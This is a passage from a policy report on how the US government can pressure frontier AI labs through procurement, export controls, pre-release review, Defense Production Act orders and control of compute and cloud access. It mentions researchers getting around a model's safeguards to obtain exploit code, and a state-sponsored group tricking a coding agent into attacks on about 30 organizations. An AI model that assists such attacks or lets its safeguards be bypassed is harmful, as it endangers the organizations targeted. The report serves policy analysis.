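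The lab generally can't recover this money from the government either. The main federal law for challenging agency decisions, the Administrative Procedure Act, lets courts cancel an unlawful action but not award damages. A suit for breach of contract might recover part of the value of the lab's own government contract, which for Anthropic was a tiny part of its revenue. Suing the official personally is also unlikely to succeed. After the NRA's victory in the Supreme Court, a lower court ruled in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. Federal officials are even better protected, since the Supreme Court has refused to allow damages suits against them for retaliation against speech.

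Whether a lab gets a quick injunction also depends on the judge. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war. Judges will usually see financial harm to one company as small next to a war, so a lab in a dispute with the Pentagon shouldn't count on early relief.

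Each new ruling also changes what contractors expect. After the D.C. Circuit's decision, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Although the court had not upheld any restriction that broad, a contractor might reasonably stop anyway, because keeping Claude out of military work while using it everywhere else requires careful records, and a mistake could lead to the loss of a contract.

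### Officials who quietly decline to contract

The Pentagon could have pressured Anthropic's partners without issuing any order. The Supreme Court has held since 1940 that the government may generally choose its own suppliers. Lin noted that this freedom would let the Pentagon enforce the February 27 order by "quietly declining" to give future contracts to companies that ignored it. Her injunction forbids further retaliation but leaves the Pentagon free to choose other vendors for lawful reasons.

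The law puts some limits on that choice. In 1996 the Supreme Court ruled that the government can't end a contract to punish the contractor for its speech, but it did not decide whether companies bidding for new work have the same protection. The government also seems to want to avoid committing to a position. When Lin asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

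Even where the law is clear, retaliation is hard to prove. Suppose a cloud company normally wins 40 percent of the contracts it bids for, and an official who resents its work for a lab secretly cuts its chances to 20 percent. The company would then lose five bids in a row about 33 percent of the time, but it would do so about 8 percent of the time even without the official's interference. Five straight losses are a reason for suspicion, but no court would find retaliation on that basis alone.

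Anthropic had unusually good evidence because the president and the Secretary had announced their motives on social media. Backpage had the sheriff's letter. A lab without such evidence has to show that a partner left because of official pressure rather than for its own reasons. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), decided a month after *Vullo*, the Supreme Court threw out a case about officials' pressure on social media companies, largely because the plaintiffs could not connect that pressure closely enough to the companies' decisions about the plaintiffs' posts.

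Informal steps can also be hard to challenge. Lin ruled against Anthropic on one of its claims against five agencies, including NASA and the Department of Commerce. All five had begun to drop Claude, but the claim required a final decision, and the record didn't show that any of them had made one.

The partners who receive quiet pressure usually know the most about it. A lab could demand their emails and testimony in a lawsuit, but it would first need enough evidence to keep the suit from being dismissed. Few partners are likely to volunteer that evidence while bidding for the next contract.

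## Export controls and government review of model releases

The Commerce Department can stop a lab's product without help from the lab's partners. On June 12, 2026, it sent Anthropic a letter, and within hours the company had taken its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, offline worldwide, three days after releasing them.

### How export law reaches users at home

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license for sending certain goods, software and technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rules, which also count some transfers inside the United States as exports. A company that gives controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, such as an engineer on a work visa, has made a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

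BIS usually publishes a list of what it controls. It can also send one company an "is informed" letter requiring it to get a license for a particular product. The letter is confidential and takes effect immediately, without public comment. Nvidia received such letters in 2025 about products bound for China, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026).

If letting someone use a model counts as exporting it, Anthropic would need a license to serve a customer in Paris or a French student in Boston. Without one, it would also have to cut off an American in Ohio, whom it could legally serve, because it can't reliably tell the American from the student. A lab that checked everyone's citizenship could keep serving Americans, so export law can stop a domestic release only until labs can do those checks, which they could probably manage given some time. They would still lose their foreign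 customers, and foreign researchers on their staff could no longer work with the model.

It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. A customer who uses Claude this way never receives its weights, the file of numbers that anyone with enough computing power could run. Weights are the clearest case for export control. The Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models under control in January 2025, and the Trump administration rescinded the rule that May.

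Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS did not treat remote access to cloud software as an export. The opinions are still on BIS's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that existing law does not cover it.

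The government's best reply is probably that access leaks some of the technology through "distillation", in which a rival lab asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The rules leave object code out of deemed exports, even though a skilled person can laboriously work back from it to the original source code. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests that a model's answer might itself be controlled "technology" if it contains information needed to build or use a controlled item, such as a tool for cyberattacks. This argument could work for an answer containing attack code, but it is much weaker for ordinary answers such as recipes, which the June 12 letter also covered.

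### The letter and the terms of return

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos, which has fewer, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

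The government and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, wrote that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. A senior White House official said the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique.

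In a letter that reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. He did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter cited the power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the power to control items that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Those services would obviously be interested in a model that finds software flaws, but that doesn't explain why Anthropic should need a license to serve Canad ​ian users, for example.

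Anthropic complied while objecting in public. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. A lab challenging such restrictions would face an obstacle that Anthropic didn't face in its case against the Pentagon, because the 2018 act exempts Commerce's export decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on judicial review. The restrictions ended before a court could test them properly.

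On June 26 Lutnick lifted the license requirement for Mythos, but only for a list of approved organizations and for Anthropic's foreign employees. He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable to the public the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to future models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious ways around those safeguards, staff to help with testing, and "a significant compute allocation".

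According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, Lutnick's final letter reserved Commerce's right to bring back the license requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments, whose exact terms are undisclosed.

In February the Pentagon had wanted Claude to refuse fewer requests, but in June the Commerce Department wanted it to refuse more and obtained a stricter safeguard than Anthropic had chosen. This kind of leverage can therefore strengthen a safety commitment as well as weaken one. But a future secretary could use the same procedure to press a lab to remove a safeguard.

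### Voluntary review and GPT-5.6

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on reviewing models before release, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order sets up a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". It also tells officials to design a "voluntary framework" under which a lab could give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before releasing it to anyone else. The lab and the government would then choose together which "trusted partners" got it early.

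The order adds that nothing in its section on model releases authorizes a mandatory licensing requirement. That statement covers only the section itself, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including export control. Lutnick's letter therefore didn't violate the order, though it made the review harder to regard as voluntary.

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone in late June, but two White House offices asked it to start with a small group, and on June 26 it did. Quartz (2026) reports that the first group had 20 partners, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer". According to Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*, OpenAI argued in its announcement that this kind of government control over access should not become permanent.

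Altman later described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration gave the model a green light. OpenAI released it to the public on July 9.

By mid-July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was dictating which companies could use the latest frontier models, which labs had previously decided for themselves. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official denied that the White House approved releases. Limiting a dangerous model to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos, is a safety commitment, and a lab no longer fully controls that commitment if officials choose the partners.

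The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and declined to publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download. It was still unpublished in October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists some of what this leaves unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether a lab may share a model with foreign governments.

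### Whether this is licensing

Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system". In Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that no single step creates a license, but together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The Foundation for American Innovation has very different politics, but agrees. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order was really setting up an involuntary preapproval regime, and that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 proved it.

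OpenAI may have been under pressure even though it agreed to wait. Its planned open release broke no law, and nobody had ordered a delay, but it agreed two weeks after Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. OpenAI's limited preview lasted 13 days, while Anthropic's shutdown lasted 18. If a day of either did a lab equal harm, the lab should accept the delay when it thinks that refusing has more than a 13/18, or 72 percent, chance of bringing on a similar shutdown. A day of shutdown probably does more harm, though, because customers have already built the model into their products. If it did three times as much, the threshold would fall to 24 percent. In late June, a lab could easily have thought the risk was higher than that.

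So "licensing" seems a fair description of the effect, although not of the law. Ordinary licensing would in some ways be better for a lab. An applicant for a building permit can read the rules, and usually knows how long a decision should take and where to appeal. A lab that shows the government an unreleased model may know what officials have told it, but the public and Congress can't check whether a competitor got the same treatment. Conner worries that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a rival's, or secretly demand changes to what a model tells its users. There is no public evidence that either has happened.

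Security is a serious reason to review models before release. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Woodward and Rogoyski recount how a Chinese state-sponsored group tricked Anthropic's coding agent into attacking roughly 30 organizations in 2025, with the AI doing an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. If trusted partners get a model a few weeks early, they can find and fix some of the flaws in their software before attackers have the same tool. A lab that profits from launching first will tend to give them less time than the public would want.

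Downloadable models weaken this case somewhat, because a government can't hold back a model that attackers already have. But the strongest closed models are still much better at cyberattacks, so delaying their release does, for now, keep a useful tool from attackers. When British and American government testers ran a simulated attack on a company's network in July 2026, the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten attempts, and Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open model, succeeded once.

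Secrecy is also easier to defend for the test than for deadlines or the appeals process, because attackers could learn from a published test which methods the government fears most. It is much harder to see how knowing a deadline or how appeals work would help them.

The labs mostly accept that the government should have a role. Days before the letter, Dario Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block models that outside assessors find too dangerous, with protection against political favoritism. His company's complaint in June was about the process. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that officials are left with emergency export controls and private pressure because they have no standard way to judge a model's risks and no remedies in proportion to them.

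### Security measure or punishment

Anthropic was already suing the government when the letter arrived, so many people suspected revenge. EFF, a digital rights group, argued that the order wasn't about legitimate national security concerns. Officials may instead have been sincerely worried and overreacted.

The most useful evidence would show whether Amazon's technique let people do anything with Fable that they couldn't already do with other public models. Anthropic tested this and found that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing center considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives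 and experts asked the White House to lift the controls. Sacks, however, said the technique enabled "operability of a cyber weapon". The government hasn't published tests to support this, so most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which has the most to gain.

Officials' treatment of similar models from other labs also helps show whether they were worried about the technology. At first, the government reportedly had no plans for export controls on comparable models, which made its motives look suspect. Then it restricted GPT-5.6, even though OpenAI had signed a contract with the Pentagon and was not in a public fight with it. This is fairly good evidence that officials were worried about the technology. They still treated the two labs unequally, making a request to OpenAI before its launch but threatening Anthropic with prosecution after its own. Part of that difference may be due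 to timing, since officials could not ask Anthropic to delay a launch that had already happened.

The quick reversal also fits a security motive. Officials told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their concerns, and they did so in 18 days. An administration that wanted to ruin the company could have kept the controls for months, since Anthropic had just filed for an initial public offering and badly needed the matter settled.

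Officials' statements point the other way. Rozenshtein notes that Hegseth celebrated the letter as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Hegseth doesn't run the Commerce Department, so his reaction is better evidence of the administration's mood than of Lutnick's reasons. But Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei reduced friction in the talks by taking a hands-off role while his co-founder Tom Brown dealt with officials. According to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), Lutnick said in September that he now trusted the company: "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." If he had cared only about a software flaw, he would probably have mentioned it.

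The security concern was probably real, but the response was probably harsher than the danger justified. Hostility toward Anthropic may have made officials less patient with it, but there isn't enough public evidence to establish that. In the Pentagon case, Judge Rita Lin could read officials' internal emails and their risk memorandum. Judging the June 12 letter equally well would require Amazon's report, the government's own tests, and the messages officials exchanged that Friday.

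### What early access tells the government

Whatever the motive, the labs now tell the government more about themselves than they used to. This is a form of the panopticon effect, in which access to information gives power. Labs that take part in the framework show officials what their next models can do before competitors or customers find out. Officials also learn roughly when each model will launch and which companies want early access.

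There are good reasons to collect this information, and some experts want more of it. A researcher at IAPS has urged the NSA to consider models that a lab keeps for internal use, since companies often use their strongest models themselves long before any release. The America First Policy Institute would require disclosure of the most capable systems at any stage of development. Otherwise, a lab could avoid review by never releasing its most dangerous model.

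The same information could make coercion more effective. An official who knows the launch date can send a letter when it will do the most damage, and one who has the list of early partners knows whom to contact. The D.C. Circuit has accepted a model's trained refusals as grounds for a supply chain risk designation, so test results that list what a model refuses to do might become evidence for another designation. The NSA decides which models the framework covers. It is part of the Pentagon, which was fighting Anthropic in court when Trump gave the NSA this role.

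The executive order calls for rules on confidentiality and on how the government may use what it learns. If those rules kept test results away from procurement officials and out of contract disputes, they would remove much of the danger. The framework is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the rules do this.

A lab's suppliers use its products and talk to officials, so they can pass on damaging information about the lab without anyone forcing them to. The report that led to the shutdown came from researchers at Amazon, which supplies and invests in Anthropic. The researchers may have acted responsibly, since a company that finds a dangerous flaw should tell someone.

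Early testing could in principle also protect a lab by giving it a favorable result to cite when officials object. But Commerce restricted Anthropic's Fable even though the US government had helped test the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

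## Government power over chips, data centers and electricity

A government that controls hardware can affect what a lab can build, years before there is a finished model to review. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than the other things a lab needs because it is detectable, excludable, quantifiable and made by few firms.

Compute is detectable because a large training run needs thousands of chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a public database, covered an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute across 86 sites. If a research group can find that much, a government with legal powers can presumably find more. Compute is also excludable because a chip's owner can refuse to let others use it, and few companies make the most advanced chips.

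It is quantifiable because anyone who knows a few facts about a data center can work out how much training it can do:

total operations = number of chips × operations per second × share of capacity in use × seconds

An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 100,000 of them running at 40 percent of capacity for 90 days would do about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Officials can therefore write a rule that applies above a set number of operations. In 2023, President Biden required labs to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations.

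Sastry and colleagues want governments to use these properties to see what labs are doing, steer computing toward beneficial uses and enforce rules against reckless development. The same powers would also help an official who wanted to punish a lab for making a safety commitment.

### New chips and installed chips

Most government powers over hardware affect chips that a lab hasn't received yet, so they work slowly. Suppose the world's total AI compute doubles every nine months while one lab is stuck with the chips it has today. After t months, the lab has this fraction of its original share:

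remaining share = 2^(−t/9)

That is 63 percent after 6 months, 40 percent after 12 and 25 percent after 18.

This report assumes that total capacity doubles every nine months. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the capacity added each quarter, rather than the total, was doubling at that rate. The total grew faster in 2025, when it tripled, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year. The table shows how a lab whose compute is frozen would do at each of these growth rates.

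| The lab's compute relative to | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A world total that doubles every nine months | 63% | 40% | 25% |
| A world total that triples every year | 58% | 33% | 19% |
| A rival that grows fourfold every year | 50% | 25% | 13% |

A lab that gets no new chips can still serve its current customers. If a cloud cutoff took away half its compute, the lab's share would fall as much as it would after nine months without new chips, and the lab would also have to turn customers away that day.

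A measure that works slowly gives courts time to act. Judge Rita Lin blocked the Pentagon's February 27 order after 27 days. If the government had instead stopped a lab's chip deliveries for 27 days, the lab would have lost about 7 percent of its share, and it might have recovered most of that once deliveries resumed.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to supply the Korean War. Its most common tool is the priority order, which requires a company to fill a defense contract before its other orders. The Pentagon uses these orders routinely, including for software. A company usually has 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject one.

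The Pentagon could hurt a lab by sending a priority order to the lab's cloud provider. If the provider has promised the lab 100,000 new chips and the Pentagon orders the use of 40,000 of them, the lab has to wait for those 40,000. It can't collect damages, because the act protects companies that break other contracts to comply. But the Pentagon has to pay for what it orders. At $2 per chip per hour, 40,000 chips cost about $700 million a year, which is reasonable if the military needs the computing but expensive if the goal is only to punish the lab.

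The act also lets the president force companies to accept contracts and "allocate materials, services, and facilities". Under the Commerce Department's rules, this can include capping how much of a material, service or facility goes to a particular use. On paper, the government could limit how much cloud capacity a lab gets, including capacity it already uses.

The government used the Defense Production Act's allocation power to ration copper and aluminum during the Korean War but has barely used it since, according to Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. To control a material's general distribution in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the military can't otherwise get enough without seriously disrupting that market. AI chips would probably qualify as scarce.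 Limiting one lab's supply would be harder to justify, unless the military needed the chips this freed up.

The Defense Production Act doesn't let the government seize a data center. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress let the act's seizure power expire in 1953. The Supreme Court had stopped President Truman from taking over the steel mills a year earlier.

In February 2026, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic itself to get Claude without the company's limits on its use for surveillance and autonomous weapons. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) reported that some experts considered this unprecedented.

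Whether it would have been legal depends on what Hegseth wanted. If he only wanted to remove the limits from the contract, the government could argue that Claude was the same product on different terms. Anthropic could reply that it doesn't sell anyone Claude without limits. The rules let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its usual terms, but the Commerce Department can override both exceptions. Rozenshtein thinks the act's broad wording on allocation arguably favors the government here.

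If Hegseth wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude, his case would have been weaker, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. In 2016 a federal judge refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone, although the government relied on a different and weaker law. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment if training a model counts as expression, which courts haven't settled.

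Refusing an order under the act is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. Rozenshtein therefore expected Anthropic to obey under protest and ask a court to intervene within days. That makes a direct order much faster than withholding chips. The lab might have to break its safety commitment before a judge decided whether the order was lawful.

By February 27 the administration had apparently dropped this threat in favor of the supply chain risk designation, according to Lawfare. The US District Court for the Northern District of California later counted the threat against the government, because it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security rather than a danger to it. The two positions don't completely contradict each other, since a military can depend on a supplier it distrusts, but forcing Anthropic to deliver more software would have been a strange response if Hegseth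 really feared sabotage.

Hegseth's threat could have worked without any order because, as Rozenshtein points out, it only had to be credible enough to change Anthropic's behavior. Senator Elizabeth Warren said Congress had not passed the act to let officials "extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). She and Senator Andy Kim warned that using the act this way would destroy its bipartisan support.

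Biden's reporting rule seems to be the only time a president has used the Defense Production Act on frontier labs as a group. The rule relied on a separate part of the act that lets the government collect information. Labs also had to report how they protected their models and what safety tests had found. Many Republicans called even this overreach, and President Trump canceled the rule in January 2025.

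Congress may soon narrow the Defense Production Act. A stopgap spending bill that became law in September moved the act's expiration date to December 11, 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). If Congress doesn't renew the act by then, agencies can't issue new priority contracts, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act lapse effects on rated contracts and orders*. The act has lapsed before, most recently in October and November 2025.

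The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would restrict priority orders to declared emergencies and disasters. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April. The restriction would be fairly weak, because a president can declare a national emergency with a signature, and dozens are already in force. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) would also limit government control of a material's civilian distribution to one year, with a possible 180-day extension. In the example above, a lab that got no new chips for that long would still fall to about a quarter of its former share.

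### Export licenses and government stakes

The government can also get what it wants from a chipmaker by offering something in return. In August 2025 Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China in exchange for export licenses. Trump said he had first asked for 20 percent. That December he agreed to let Nvidia sell China a better chip, the H200, in exchange for 25 percent of the revenue.

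These deals were legally doubtful, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law forbids fees for license applications. But neither company wanted to sue the agency that decides on its licenses. The deals show that officials will attach license conditions that have little to do with security. There is no public evidence that they have asked for a condition about an American lab.

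Nvidia might find such a condition easy to accept, because when it has more orders than chips, it loses very little by refusing one lab and selling the same chips to someone else. However, Nvidia can't easily stop a cloud company from renting out chips the company already owns. A bargain with Nvidia would therefore work best against a lab that was buying Nvidia chips for its own data centers, and it would take months to have much effect.

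Congress is close to removing some of the licenses that officials could bargain with. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defense bill. One would ban, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell line. The president couldn't bargain over exceptions to a flat ban unless Congress let him, but he could still bargain over the H200, which the government licenses for export to China case by case.

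Government ownership is another source of influence. In August 2025 the United States took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel, two weeks after Trump had called for its chief executive to resign. The government paid for the stake with $8.9 billion it had already awarded to Intel under other programs. It got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

The government's stake in Intel gives officials little power over labs today, since Intel makes few of the chips that labs use. It would give them more if Intel became a major alternative to TSMC. Ownership could also make a government more careful, because it would lose money if it damaged the company's business. The House bill on the Defense Production Act would limit the use of that program's money to buy stakes.

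### Buyer priority and chip location

The GAIN AI Act, which Congress considered in 2025, would have required chipmakers to certify that American customers had a right of first refusal before exporting advanced chips to China or certain other countries, according to the Congressional Record (2025). Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) adds that chipmakers would have had to fill outstanding American orders and could not have offered foreign buyers better prices.

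In October 2025, the Senate passed a measure prioritizing American customers for AI chips as part of the defense bill, but the House version left it out. That December, Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) reported that people close to the negotiations expected the final law to omit the measure, which it did.

A law like this might protect an unpopular lab, because a chipmaker that turned the lab away could lose its right to export. But officials would decide whether the chipmaker's certificate was true. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* warns that the bill's ambiguous wording would make it easy to reach arbitrary conclusions about who had complied. An administration could accept one company's certificate and reject another's, giving it a new way to pressure chipmakers.

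The Chip Security Act, which lawmakers have also considered adding to this year's defense bill, would help the government find smuggled chips. Companies would have to verify where their chips were by inspecting facilities, providing statements or having the chips answer electronic signals. A signal in a fiber-optic cable travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 kilometers of it, since the signal has to go there and back. A smuggler can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away but can't make it seem closer.

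The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing from Nvidia, which did not comment.

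The Chip Security Act as drafted requires only a way to check a chip's location. Officials would learn little about a frontier lab from location checks, because its largest data centers are already easy to find. The danger is that chips that report their location could later be made to require permission to keep running. Sastry and colleagues discuss such remote enforcement as a way to stop dangerous training. Whoever gave the permission could then shut down a lab's installed hardware as quickly as a cloud company can cut off a customer.

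### Identity checks on cloud customers

On his last full day in office in January 2021, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify the identities of foreign customers. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule that would also have made the companies report foreigners who trained powerful models, and would have let the department tell them to restrict certain foreign accounts. Biden left office a year later without completing the rule.

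The proposed rule would have required cloud companies to check the identity of all their customers to learn which were foreign. It would not have given the government direct power over an American lab, but a later rule could have used the same system for Americans. Amazon doesn't need an identity check to know that it rents computers to Anthropic, but such checks would make it harder for a lab under pressure to rent computers quietly through a small provider or another company. Once such a system exists, an order to close an account could take effect within hours.

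Security is a good reason for these checks. A foreign group that can't buy advanced chips can rent them instead, and a cloud company can't stop this if it doesn't know its customers. Sastry and colleagues also suggest that cloud companies report the largest training runs, so that a developer can't hide a dangerous project by renting hardware.

### Permits, power and local votes

State and local officials make many of the decisions about a data center's land and electricity. In August 2025, after residents objected to how much water and power a proposed data center would use, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against the project, which local reporters had linked to Amazon. The developer then pursued the project without the city.

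A local health department can also affect a data center's power supply. In July 2025, the health department in Shelby County, Tennessee, gave xAI a permit for 15 gas turbines to power Colossus 1, its Memphis data center. Anthropic now rents the whole site, so its computing there depends partly on permits that another company holds.

Federal regulators also have some control over electricity. In November 2024 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission rejected, 2 to 1, a plan to supply more power to an Amazon data center directly from the nuclear plant next door. Amazon and the plant's owner had to redesign the deal, which took until June 2025.

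These decisions mostly affect future capacity, so a refusal would not affect a lab until months or years later. Power companies can act much faster on a data center that is already running. A 2025 Texas law requires large new electricity users to have equipment that lets the grid operator cut their power in an emergency. The law is meant to prevent blackouts, and using it against a lab outside an emergency would be illegal.

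Data center permits are hard to use against a single lab. Towns usually object to noise, water use or higher electricity bills rather than to an AI company's policies, and they may not know who will rent the building. A president who wanted a permit refused would often have to persuade officials from another party. No American government is known to have used a data center permit to make a frontier lab change a safety commitment.

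The federal government can more easily help the companies it likes. An order Trump signed in July 2025 offers faster permits and financial support to large data center projects, and lets any of four cabinet secretaries add others to the list. The government can also use the Defense Production Act to pay for energy projects. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) gives the example of a pipeline to bring natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York. Such favoritism could hold a lab back even if the government refused it nothing. If its competitors got power two years earlier, it would fall behind much as the frozen lab would.

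### Warnings about abuse

In a 2024 paper, Sastry and colleagues recommend compute governance but acknowledge that governments could misuse it. They warn about threats to privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and the concentration of power, and say that subtle details of a policy's design could decide whether it does more good than harm. Several of them worked at OpenAI at the time, so they had some reason to worry about state control of labs, although they were also proposing more state control.

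They suggest several safeguards. One is to exempt small-scale computing, which protects universities and ordinary businesses but not frontier labs. A more useful one here is to restrict compute only for risks that justify acting in advance. A training run that might produce a dangerous cyberweapon could meet that test, but a lab's refusal to sign a contract would not, since the government can choose another supplier.

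Sastry and colleagues also want every control to come with substantive and procedural protections. For chips, these could include published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right to appeal before deliveries stop. Such rules would hinder the government little if it were only withholding new chips, because waiting a few weeks to stop deliveries barely changes what a lab can do. They would be harder to follow in an emergency, such as a model already helping people attack hospitals, when officials would need to act the same day.

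The paper also considers multiparty control, in which several parties would have to agree before a risky training run could start. The same idea could apply to shutting one down. If the government, the chip's owner and an independent body each held a digital key, and a shutdown needed two of the three, no single official could turn off a lab's chips. But this wouldn't help much if the government could also pressure the owner by threatening its other contracts.

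## Cloud providers and investors

A lab's cloud providers and investors can pass on pressure from a government, but they can also press the lab for their own reasons, such as protecting an investment. The difference matters in court because *Bantam Books* and the cases that followed it restrain officials, not a provider that drops a lab on its own initiative. Outsiders often can't tell which has happened, since a company that gives in to an official has good reason to say the decision was its own.

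### Supplier, shareholder, rival and contractor

Amazon, Google and Microsoft each supply Anthropic, own shares in it, compete with it and hold Pentagon contracts. Nvidia deals with both the labs and the Pentagon largely through other companies. The table's figures for Anthropic come from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) and Fortune (2026). The figures for OpenAI are terms that it and its partners announced in 2025 and early 2026.

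| Company | Investment in Anthropic | Anthropic's minimum cloud spending | Ties to OpenAI | Own models | Pentagon business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Stake capped at 12% | $110.0 billion by April 2036 | Agreed to invest up to $50 billion; $38 billion cloud contract, later expanded | Nova | Cloud contract |
| Google | About 14%, capped at 14.99% | $121.3 billion by July 2033 | Rents it some computing | Gemini | Cloud contract |
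| Microsoft | Committed $5 billion | $44.9 billion by May 2033 | About 27% in October 2025; OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of cloud services | MAI | Cloud contract |
| Nvidia | Committed $10 billion | None listed, as it sells mainly to cloud companies | Agreed to invest $30 billion | Nemotron | Mostly inside other companies' hardware |

A company that both rents computers to a lab and invests in it can partly comply with an official who wants to pressure the lab. For example, if the Pentagon threatened Amazon's military contracts, Amazon could keep renting computers to Anthropic but quietly delay its next investment.

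### What Anthropic owes

Anthropic had to disclose much of this when it prepared to sell shares to the public. It submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 and amended it a week later. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by then the company had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that about $213.8 billion of that either depends on conditions, such as a supplier finding financing, or comes from contracts that one side can end.

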